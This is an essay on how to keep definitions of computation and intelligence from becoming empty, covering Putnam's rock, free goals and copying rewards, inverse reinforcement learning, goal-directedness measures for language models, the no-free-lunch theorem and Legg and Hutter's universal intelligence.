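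Every row is correct, so under this labelling the stone computes exclusive-or. But you can find the exclusive-or of 1 and 0 by looking up the row with those inputs and reading the answer, without using the temperature column. If you change the last column to 0, 0, 0, 1, the same stone computes AND. There are 16 mappings from two bits to one, and the stone "computes" each of them under some labelling, so learning that it computes exclusive-or under some labelling gives zero bits of information about the stone. The person who wrote the labels supplied all four bits needed to specify the last column, one for each answer.

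With more inputs, it is easier to see that the interpreter, not the stone, computes the answers. Exclusive-or extends to 20 bits as *parity*, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Twenty bits have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so the interpreter would have to divide the same three degrees into steps of about three millionths of a degree and write an answer next to each one.

An engineer can compute the same thing with a chain of 19 exclusive-or gates. In that circuit, a high voltage on any wire means 1 and a low voltage means 0. This labelling fits on one line whether the circuit has two inputs or 20, and it contains none of the answers.

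### Whether it would have worked on other inputs

Chalmers's main reply to Putnam is that an automaton's table also covers what would happen in situations that don't arise. If B follows A in the table, then the object must go into *b* whenever it is in *a*, however it got there. Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways. If a cloud had passed at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state with no label. And if the automaton has further states that it didn't visit between 12:00 and 12:07, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but Chalmers points out that this holds only given what reaches the rock from outside during the next minute.

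The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes a rock warming in the sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0 and 1 in alternation, the rock seems to be a NOT gate that feeds its output back to itself. But in the evening, a rock at the first temperature gets colder instead of warmer, so the supposed computation doesn't happen.

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays at whatever setting someone gives it. The judge matches the states the automaton actually visits to the states the object goes through with the dial at its first setting. The judge then matches any remaining automaton states to states the object would have gone through with the dial at its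 second setting, its third and so on. The object now also satisfies the table's entries for unvisited states, so it implements every automaton that has no inputs. Clocks and dials are common (scratches on a rock could serve as a dial), so this is nearly as bad as Putnam's result.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the machine can only run through a fixed sequence until it repeats. He remarks that a wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person's whole life. When an automaton has inputs, its next state also depends on them, so a clock and a dial are no longer enough to implement it.

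A weaker result holds even when the reading of inputs and outputs is fixed. If a system gives the right outputs, has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. The machine that always answers 0 would therefore implement the prime-tester if it also kept a list of the numbers it had received. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows. The result matters for a definition that requires a particular process inside the system, but not for one that depends only on the input-output mapping, as long as the judge can't relabel the outputs.

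In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends another weak version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, the list of states it goes through. Chalmers had already granted that the rock can match a trace, but he and Bishop disagree about whether anything more should matter for the mind. I think Bishop's result is a good reason to require more than a matching trace when judging definitions. A judge who looks only at the record of one finished run, and may label it freely, can find any computation in any object.

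The exclusive-or stone needs a different answer, because it can meet the requirement about other inputs. If someone warms the stone to 12 °C by hand, it has the inputs 1, 0 and the output 1, because that one temperature is labelled as both. The same is true of any other row. Chalmers says there will generally be further restrictions on what can count as an input or an output, but doesn't specify them.

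### Causes and parts

The obvious restriction is that the output must be a separate state that the inputs cause. Without it, someone could take two light switches screwed to a board and connected to nothing, let "up" mean 1, and declare that the board's output is 1 whenever the switches are in different positions. The board would then give the correct exclusive-or for every setting. The switches at the top and bottom of a staircase that control the same lamp do meet the restriction. Flipping either one changes the lamp, so if the lamp is off when both switches are down, it is on exactly when they differ. The lamp is a separate object with its own label (on means 1), and it can be read without looking at the switches.

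Causal accounts of computation require this kind of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on such an account the warming rock isn't a NOT gate, because the sun, not the previous temperature, causes each new temperature. Chalmers describes a machine's state as a list of components. He also requires each component to correspond to its own region of the object, and the components to affect each other as the machine's rules specify. A fake can still meet this requirement by copying a record of all the components and inputs into every region at every step. With three components, though, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. No real object could do this. Chalmers admits that his account wrongly accepts such an object in principle. It may also wrongly reject some real computers, because those with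 virtual memory move values from one place to another as space becomes free.

Under the stricter mechanistic accounts, something is a computer only if it has organised parts whose function is to process its states according to a rule. This excludes stones and walls, which have no such function, and allows for mistakes. If a pocket calculator with a broken part shows 2 + 2 = 5, it has failed to add under a mechanistic account, whereas under a causal account it has correctly computed some other function. To apply a mechanistic account, however, a judge has to know what the parts are for. An electrician can explain this for the staircase light, but finding out may take years of research for a system that nobody designed part by part.

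Curtis-Trudel counts seven families of restriction in the literature, including these, and judged in 2024 that none had clearly won. Curtis-Trudel suggests giving up the search for one that works everywhere. Perhaps every object does implement every automaton under some labelling, but Putnam's recipe needs a new labelling for each automaton. Once someone fixes the labelling, we need an experiment to find out what the object computes. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what we are counting, since it may be 52 cards or one pack. This doesn't make counting trivial, because people who ask how many there are usually make clear what they want counted.

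Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably keep walls from counting as computers, but that it would miss the deeper problem, which is that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass and always depends on an observer. His objection matters if the question is whether the brain is a computer by nature. It doesn't prevent us from judging a definition of intelligence, because once the observer has chosen what a high voltage means, the circuit determines whether the lamp lights.

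### How long the labelling may be

Some critics of Putnam object that his states are unnatural jumbles. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. We can instead measure the length of a labelling's description, which is a matter of degree, since an arbitrary labelling has a long description. A labelling that makes the stone compute a randomly chosen function from 20 bits to one bit will almost certainly need a description of about a million bits.

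A fixed limit on the labelling's length doesn't work, however. For parity, the interpreter can replace the million answers with a short rule that numbers the temperature steps in binary and gives the output 1 if a step's number contains an odd count of 1s. This rule would pass almost any limit, but it is the definition of parity, and the stone still contributes nothing. A fixed limit could also exclude people. Someone who speaks no Hungarian needs a dictionary and a grammar to understand a Hungarian speaker, and these make a very long labelling. But they contain none of the speaker's answers to questions about history or arithmetic, and they work equally well for every other Hungarian speaker.

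We can therefore compare the length of the labelling with the length of the shortest program that would produce the same behaviour without the object. If they are about equally long, the object explains nothing. This comparison doesn't settle small cases, because a mapping from two binary inputs to one binary output takes only four bits to specify, and any labelling written out in words is longer than that. In such cases, it helps to check whether the labelling also works for other objects. The rule about high and low voltages applies to any circuit made of the same parts, and under it some circuits compute AND and others compute exclusive-or, whereas the stone's labels were made for one result.

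A defender of the stone can't shorten the labelling by inventing one word for all of it, because the word's definition counts toward the length too.

A short labelling can still take a lot of work to apply. "Label each state with the prime factors of its input number" is a brief instruction, but following it means factoring the numbers. *Computational complexity* is the study of how much time and memory a problem takes, and the forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* argues that the wall and the rock fail on those grounds. So a judge should check how much computing the labelling requires as well as how long it is.

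### The rule in practice

Anyone judging a system should first state the rule they will use to read its inputs and outputs. The rule should be short compared with the behaviour it is meant to explain, and they should test it on inputs they didn't use to choose it.

It may seem unreasonable to ask for the labelling in advance, since scientists often have to discover how to read a system. The zoologist Karl von Frisch could hardly have known before watching honeybees that the angle of a returning bee's dance indicates the direction of food relative to the sun. But once he had found the pattern, anyone could put a dish of sugar water somewhere new and check whether the dances pointed to it. A judge can likewise use some of a system's behaviour to work out a labelling, as long as the labelling then stays fixed for the rest. (Fixing it doesn't prevent the judge from choosing the system's goal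 in hindsight, which causes similar trouble.)

Testing on new inputs quickly exposes a labelling that someone has fitted only to old results. If the labelling has no bearing on the new cases and each answer is 0 or 1, it has an even chance of being right each time, so its chance of getting 20 in a row right is one in 1,048,576. But the parity rule for the stone would pass this test every time, because the rule itself computes the new answers. We can find out that the stone isn't needed only by comparing the rule's length with that of a parity program, or by trying the rule on a different object.

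The rule allows both ways of reading Curtis-Trudel's circuit, because they are equally short and will both pass when tested on new inputs. So someone who says the circuit computes AND has to add that 5 volts counts as 1, and has to read the next circuit the same way.

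## Fix the goal before judging success

A judge who has fixed how to read a system's inputs and outputs knows what the system did, but not whether it succeeded, and many definitions of intelligence depend on success. In *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak summarises a 2016 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton worries that this leaves open what a goal is and how to tell whether a system has one. If the judge may look at what the system did and declare that to be its goal, every system achieves its goals perfectly.

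### Every policy is optimal for some goal

Take any policy π that settles on one action after each history, and define a reward function that pays for doing what π does:

R(*h*, *a*) = 1 if π takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

1. No action ever earns more than 1.
2. An agent that follows π earns 1 at every step.
3. So no policy can earn more than π does, which makes π optimal.

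The proof doesn't depend on what π does, so π could be the policy of a chess champion or of a machine with a jammed lever. The proof still works if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If a run can end early, an agent might gain by departing from π to keep the run going, so the reward has to stay at 0 permanently after the first departure. If π chooses actions at random, an even simpler method works, because a reward function that is always 0 makes every policy optimal.

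In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky considers the hypothesis that "the lottery wanted 6-39-45-46-48-36 to win" on a particular day in October 2008. If that was the goal, the lottery machine was extremely successful, since a random draw of six balls from 49 would produce those numbers only about once in 14 million attempts. But any other draw would have been just as impressive if its numbers were taken as the goal.

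### Three cells in a row

Suppose a system occupies one of three cells in a row. From each cell it moves left or right, and moving into a wall leaves it in place. A policy is a choice of L or R for each cell, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. For example, under RLL the system moves right from the left-hand cell and left from the other two. A policy passes if the rules allow a goal for which it is optimal from every starting cell.

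| What the judge may count as the goal | Policies that pass | Content in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any rewards for any moves | 8 | 0 |
| Any rewards for occupying cells, unless all three pay the same | 6 | 0.4 |
| Occupying one cell, chosen afterwards | 4 | 1 |
| Occupying the right-hand cell | 1 | 3 |

The first row corresponds to the proof above. In the last row, only RRR goes straight to the right-hand cell and stays there. If the judge may pick the cell afterwards, LLL also passes, with the left-hand cell as its goal. Allowing the middle cell as a goal adds RLL and RRL. Both moves lead out of that cell, so the best a system can do is return every second step, as these two policies do.

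The second row allows goals such as "occupy either end", so LLR and LRR also pass. Only LRL and RLR still fail. LRL stays in the left-hand cell if it starts there, but otherwise moves back and forth between the other two. No assignment of rewards to cells makes that optimal unless all three rewards are equal.

### What a free goal costs

If a judge is free to choose the goal, nothing counts as a mistake. When a thermostat heats only when the house is hot, the judge can say that its goal is extreme temperatures and that it meets this goal very well.

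The same problem affects comparisons. If we choose each player's reward function to fit the moves they made, a grandmaster and a beginner who loses in ten moves both play optimally, so neither counts as more intelligent than the other.

The free goal doesn't help with prediction either, because there is a copying reward for every way the system might continue.

### Working out goals from behaviour

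People learn each other's goals by watching, and *inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to make a program do the same. The program observes what someone does and looks for the reward function they are pursuing. The method immediately ran into the problem of free goals. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call this problem *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere.

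Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose a reward function that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. This excludes the all-zero function, under which all policies do equally well. It less clearly excludes the copying reward, under which every departure from the policy loses a full point. The method also assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to identify the goal a system is optimising, from measuring how far the system is optimising any goal at all.

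Inferring a person's goals from their behavior is harder without the assumption that they act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, and any reward function will fit it, because there is always a planner that turns that reward function into that policy.

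The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this isn't enough. Any pair that fits the policy contains the information needed to reproduce it, so no pair can have a description much shorter than the policy's own. But three silly pairs come very close to that minimum:

- a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with the copying reward
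- a planner that grabs the smallest immediate reward, with the copying reward turned negative

The last of these comes from a general trick. If you reverse the sign of someone's reward function and reverse their planner to match, the policy stays the same, and the description of the two together barely gets longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who likes cheese and is good at getting it from someone who hates cheese and always acts against their own preferences.

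A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than the silly ones. For example, people will pay more or less for goods depending on irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and a full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for wine and for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible account is longer, and they state it as a conjecture. Their results also depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. They conclude that observers need assumptions about what people want, or how rational they are, that observation alone can't supply.

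Someone judging a system's intelligence is trying to find out how well it plans. If the judge works out the system's goal by assuming that it plans well, the fact that it achieves that goal can't then count as evidence of good planning.

### "It maximises a utility function"

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. *Coherence arguments* support the idea that rational agents maximise expected utility, by showing that for any agent that doesn't, some other strategy sometimes does better and never does worse. Some people inferred that a very intelligent AI would have to be a maximiser, and would therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses the copying construction to show that this doesn't follow. Every policy, even that of a robot that only twitches, maximises some utility function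 over histories, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it is a maximiser.

Shah considers the underlying theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It still has content despite this, because most of its axioms concern choices between lotteries, and some patterns of such choices violate them. But someone who sees only the one history an agent brings about can always suppose the agent ranks that history highest.

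A lot therefore depends on what the utility function may be about. The standard example of incoherence is someone who pays to swap A for B, pays again to swap B for C, and pays again to get A back. If utility may depend on the date, these trades are coherent for someone who likes B best on Mondays, C on Tuesdays and A on Wednesdays. The theorem allows such preferences. People who find them absurd are assuming that sensible goals concern a few broad features of the world, which is reasonable, but they have to state that assumption.

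*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that agents are under pressure to become goal-directed. Both may be right about how agents tend to develop. But a definition that counts a system as intelligent if it maximises some utility function is still empty, because even an agent that resisted this pressure would satisfy it.

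### How economists answered the same complaint

Economists faced this complaint much earlier. In 1938 Paul Samuelson began inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases. An obvious objection is that a consumer who is indifferent between everything could have bought anything, so a constant utility function explains every possible purchase.

The answer was to restrict the utility functions in advance. Suppose consumers always prefer more of a good to less, and one of them shops twice.

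| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Buys | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |
| Second trip | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 8 |

On the first trip, the shopper could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining 2 on two extra pears. They didn't, so they must like 4 apples and 2 pears at least as much as 2 apples and 6 pears, and therefore more than 2 apples and 4 pears. By the same reasoning, the second trip shows that they like 2 apples and 4 pears more than 4 apples and 2 pears. No utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit can fit both choices.

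Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no loop like this, of any length, then all the purchases fit some utility function in which more is better. This made it possible to refute the claim that a shopper is maximising utility by finding such a loop in their receipts.

The claim is weak, though. If the shopper buys whole fruit and spends the full budget of 10, there are six possible baskets on each trip, which makes 36 pairs. Only 4 of the pairs form a loop, so the condition excludes log₂(36/32), or about 0.17 bits. More trips can exclude more, but only if prices change in a way that makes loops possible. If prices stay the same and the shopper's budget doubles, no pair of purchases can form a loop, so the receipts can't be used to test the claim. The assumption can also be wrong, since few people want twice as much cough medicine. Passing the test shows that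 a shopper is consistent, but not that the shopper is clever.

### Naming the goal in advance

The most direct repair is to state the goal before looking at the results. Legg and Hutter do this by making the rewards part of the environment. In the three cells, it is worth three bits instead of one.

The difficulty is that the system may want something else. A grandmaster who is trying to lose to a child will look hopeless to a judge who has written down "win". With people and language models, the judge can ask them to pursue the goal, but they may not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure how hard language models try. Their score is

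goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an unreliable ruler. Suppose there are three blocks, of 5, 7 and 9 cm. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 14 cm on average. If the model's measurements are good enough for it to average 15.5 cm, but its towers average 15 cm, it has gained 1 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.5 cm, so it scores 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

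Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by separately asking it for the height of a single block, recording its errors, and simulating the towers it would build with errors of that size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. Newer models may well behave differently, but failure at a named goal can still come from a lack of ability or a lack of effort. For any definition that relies on success, a low score is therefore much weaker evidence than a high one.

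A judge who doesn't know the goal can still guess it from some of the behaviour, write the guess down, and test it on the rest of the behaviour, as with a labelling.

### Charging for the goal's description

The judge can also leave the choice of goal open but count the bits needed to state the goal. In the three cells, a copying reward has to specify one move for each cell. Stating that reward takes three bits and rules out exactly three bits' worth of policies, so the judge gains nothing.

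Likewise, naming one of the 14 million possible lottery draws as the goal takes about 24 bits, the same as reporting the draw. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the discussion under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, granting that stating the goal instead of the output may not save much for a single problem.

Goals become useful when they cover many situations. In a row of 1,000 cells, a policy takes 1,000 bits to write out, while naming one cell as the destination takes about 10. If those 10 bits correctly predict what the system does from all 1,000 cells, the goal describes the same behavior in far fewer bits.

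*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a definition by Kosoy that penalizes the description length of the utility function in this way. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that requires searching through all possible utility functions. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner is a further problem if the judge penalizes the complexity of the goal but not of the planner. The penalty therefore has to cover both, though even then it won't distinguish a goal from its reverse.

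Even when a goal is short, a shorter rule that doesn't mention a goal may predict the same behavior. For a system that always goes right, "always go right" predicts every move just as well as "reach the right-hand end".

### Comparing the goal with a mechanism

That suggests asking whether we can predict the system better from its goal than from its mechanism. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to something when doing so helps us predict it. Sutton adopted this view. According to Matuschak, Sutton calls a system goal-seeking if people understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The answer can depend on who is asking. A resident does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 °C, while a technician repairing it needs to think about the wiring.

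Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation:

1. List possible *devices*, each of which maps inputs directly to outputs, and possible *agents*, each of which has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it.
2. Give the two lists equal probability to begin with.
3. Work out how probable the observed behaviour is on each list, and apply Bayes' rule.

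The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were over 900 to one that it was an agent. It then took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was 36 steps away. Despite the clumsy route, the odds in favour of an agent rose to nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. So the method measures whether a system has a goal, and a definition of intelligence would also have to include how well the system pursues it.

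The results depend on which goals and devices are listed. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but the list of goals included only the four balloons, not "avoid walls". If the list of devices includes every possible program, some of those programs contain a goal and a planner, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing computing time, which increases the penalty for devices that contain a planner.

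MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with pure chance rather than with a mechanism. In their example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and then moves. To measure how strongly the mouse is pursuing the cheese, they construct, for each level of success it could have, the most random policy that reaches that level. The mouse's score is how well the best of these policies predicts its behavior, minus how well a coin toss does. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores about 0.28. A goal that the mouse can't affect scores 0, as does a constant utility function.

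MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the goal can be about the system's own actions, as with the copying reward, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore measure goals about other things, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and warn that measuring how far a language model pursues its own text would reveal little. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. They note that making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance would fix this.

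Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of this is an objective measurement. They argue that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering about is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards it. That is true, but every behaviour then scores zero, which is correct if the score measures how much the goal helps with prediction.

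Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win within the hour, and the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Observers who have seen only one match or one maze can't tell these goals apart. Sometimes they can find out by changing the situation. If they add a fourth cell to the right of the three, a system that wanted the third cell will stop there, or at least keep returning to it, while one that wanted to be as far right as possible will go on. But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores only show how well a formal model fits a system. A judge of definitions can accept that if the model is stated beforehand and the fit can turn out to be bad.

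Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked beyond behaviour for evidence of a goal. They had a language model navigate a grid to a target, compared its moves with the best possible ones, and examined its internal states. These states contained a rough map, with approximate positions for the model and its target, and the moves broadly fitted the map. A reward function a judge made up to match the moves would have no such counterpart inside the model, except by luck.

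## State which tasks count, and how much

Once the goal is fixed, a judge can say how well a system did at one task, but most people expect intelligence to involve more than that. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly, so a definition based only on multiplication would rank it above every mathematician. A definition therefore has to specify which tasks count and how much. Including every possible task and counting them all equally makes the definition empty again, though it might seem the fairest choice.

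### Counting every task equally

Each of the 256 mappings of the three-input device can serve as a task for a learner. The learner sees the correct outputs for seven of the eight input combinations and must guess the output for the last one, 111.

1. The seven outputs can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns.
2. Each pattern fits exactly two mappings, one that gives 0 for 111 and one that gives 1.
3. The learner has seen the same evidence in both cases, so it makes the same guess.
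4. That guess is right for one of the two mappings and wrong for the other.

So every method is right for exactly 128 of the 256 mappings, or 128 on average if it guesses by tossing a coin. This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Under the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen, when averaged over all possible tasks with equal weight.

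The table compares three methods, first with equal weights and then with two other ways of choosing the tasks.

| How the learner guesses the output for 111 | All 256 mappings equally | Only the 37 that follow the majority for at least six combinations | All 256, with 1/16 of the weight on majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority of the three inputs | 50% | 78% | 53% |
| The opposite of the majority | 50% | 22% | 47% |
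| The more common of the seven outputs seen | 50% | 38% | 47% |

A definition that used the first column would give every learner the same score, so we would learn nothing about a system from its score. Including the seven outputs the learner has already seen would help a little, because a learner that forgets them would do worse than one that remembers. But the score would measure only memory, so a lookup table that stored the seven outputs and tossed a coin for the eighth would tie for the highest score.

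Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an even smaller example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This holds whether the method predicts bad or tasty oatmeal after two bad mornings. The theorem in this form treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it may fail if some are worse than others.

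### What equal weights assume

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Machine learning researchers often choose between methods by *cross-validation*, which means testing each one on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. On Wolpert's original reading, this is no more justified than keeping the one that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that nobody has justified the equal weights, and that adopting them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had rejected equal weights as an account of inductive reasoning for the same reason. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) also traces the theorem to the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely.

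Even slightly unequal weights make evidence useful. Suppose majority rule has 1/16 of the weight and the other 255 mappings share the rest equally. If the first seven outputs all follow the majority, the chance that the eighth does too is 17/18, or about 94%, instead of 50% with equal weights. The last column of the table shows a smaller advantage because it averages over all the patterns a learner might see, most of which don't come from majority rule.

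In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that one learner generalises better than another when its guesses are more closely aligned with the tasks found in the real world. For example, guessing the majority works well if most devices are near-majority devices, but terribly if most do the reverse.

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, many standard algorithms need both data and a *model*, which is a class of rules that the user thinks worth considering. We can require such an algorithm to do as well as possible with whatever model it gets, though not to succeed whatever the world is like. By that standard, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data is better than choosing the one with the most. Likewise, someone must supply the tasks and their weights before a definition of intelligence can rank anything.

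### Universal intelligence

The best-known proposal for the weights comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They turn their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

- π is the agent's policy, which may include random choices.
- μ is an environment, with its goal built in as rewards.
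- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Environments with an element of chance are included.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent following π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the description length of the environment in bits, measured in a chosen programming language. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs this language the *reference machine*.
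- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of description.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their examples of an environment is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will notice after a while and switch.

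An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about a billionth. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights above zero can't add up to a finite total.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. If an IQ test asks how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but its fifth term is 58, which would be marked wrong.

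This preference is also why the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure. The proof for the device paired each mapping with another of equal weight, so every gain came with an equal loss. We can also pair an environment that continues the sequence with 10 with one that continues it with 58, but the program for the first is shorter and so has more weight. An agent that guesses 10 therefore gains more in the first environment than it loses in the second. When critics objected that the theorem made universal intelligence impossible, Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply because their weights aren't uniform. They acknowledged that a more general theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but knew of none.

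The weights also reduce the influence of luck. Suppose a game in which twenty $10 notes lie on a table, and the player is asked "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but a yes to that one gets the player shot. A player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say no and survive. A program for this game has to include the exception, so it will usually be longer than a program for the same game without it. The player's luck here therefore counts for less than their failure in the ordinary game.

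### Which policies score low

Legg and Hutter show how their measure would rank several agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. It would do extremely well in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue would be useless in nearly all the others.

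A simple learner beats both of them. It keeps a table of which actions have led to which rewards, takes the most promising action 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. But it does badly in an environment that rewards an agent whenever its action differs from the previous one. Alternating between "up" and "down" would be enough, but this learner doesn't keep track of its last action. A learner that remembers its last two actions can solve the problem.

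That learner still fails at a task modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down on the next step. Over the two steps, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting, so an agent that looks two steps ahead will climb. An agent that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom except when it climbs at random.

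The measure is not empty, because agents that are random, narrow, forgetful or short-sighted cannot score high. The highest possible score belongs to *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI uses the formula's weights as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in, updates them as it observes more, and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

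Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact value of Υ, because no program can compute description lengths in general. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments. They compare this to testing whether a sequence is random. No finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random, but if we defined randomness as passing a particular set, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that still passed. They prefer to keep the definition and improve the tests.

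### The choice of reference machine

Switching to another programming language changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. But the constant appears in an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

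Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found out how large the effect can be. Their main construction works like this:

1. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that behaves just like the usual weighted mixture of environments for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, its rewards are zero from then on.
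3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets almost all the weight.
4. An AIXI that uses this machine will do nothing, because trying anything else would almost certainly cost it all its future rewards.

AIXI never discovers its mistake, because while it does nothing, it observes exactly what it would observe in the usual mixture. It gives up this policy only if it expects almost no reward from it.

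The trick works for bad policies too. Suppose an agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the favoured policy is right about only one bit in three. AIXI will stick to that policy, even though random guessing would be right half the time. An AIXI with a badly chosen reference machine can score almost as low as any agent can when we measure it with an ordinary one. We can also rig the measure so that an ordinary AIXI scores close to 0 while the best agents score close to 1. With a suitable machine for the measure, an agent that does nothing can even score as close to the maximum as we like.

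For agents that care only about a fixed number of steps, Leike and Hutter go further and describe a machine on which every policy gets exactly the same score. Before the machine runs an environment, it scrambles the agent's actions with a random key. All the keys have equal weight, so the rewards don't depend on what the agent does. These equal weights make the definition empty, as they do in the no-free-lunch theorem.

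Universal intelligence isn't empty once someone has fixed a reasonable reference machine. But every policy that a program can carry out scores near the top on some reference machine. The judge therefore has to name the machine, like the labelling and the goal, before looking at the agents.

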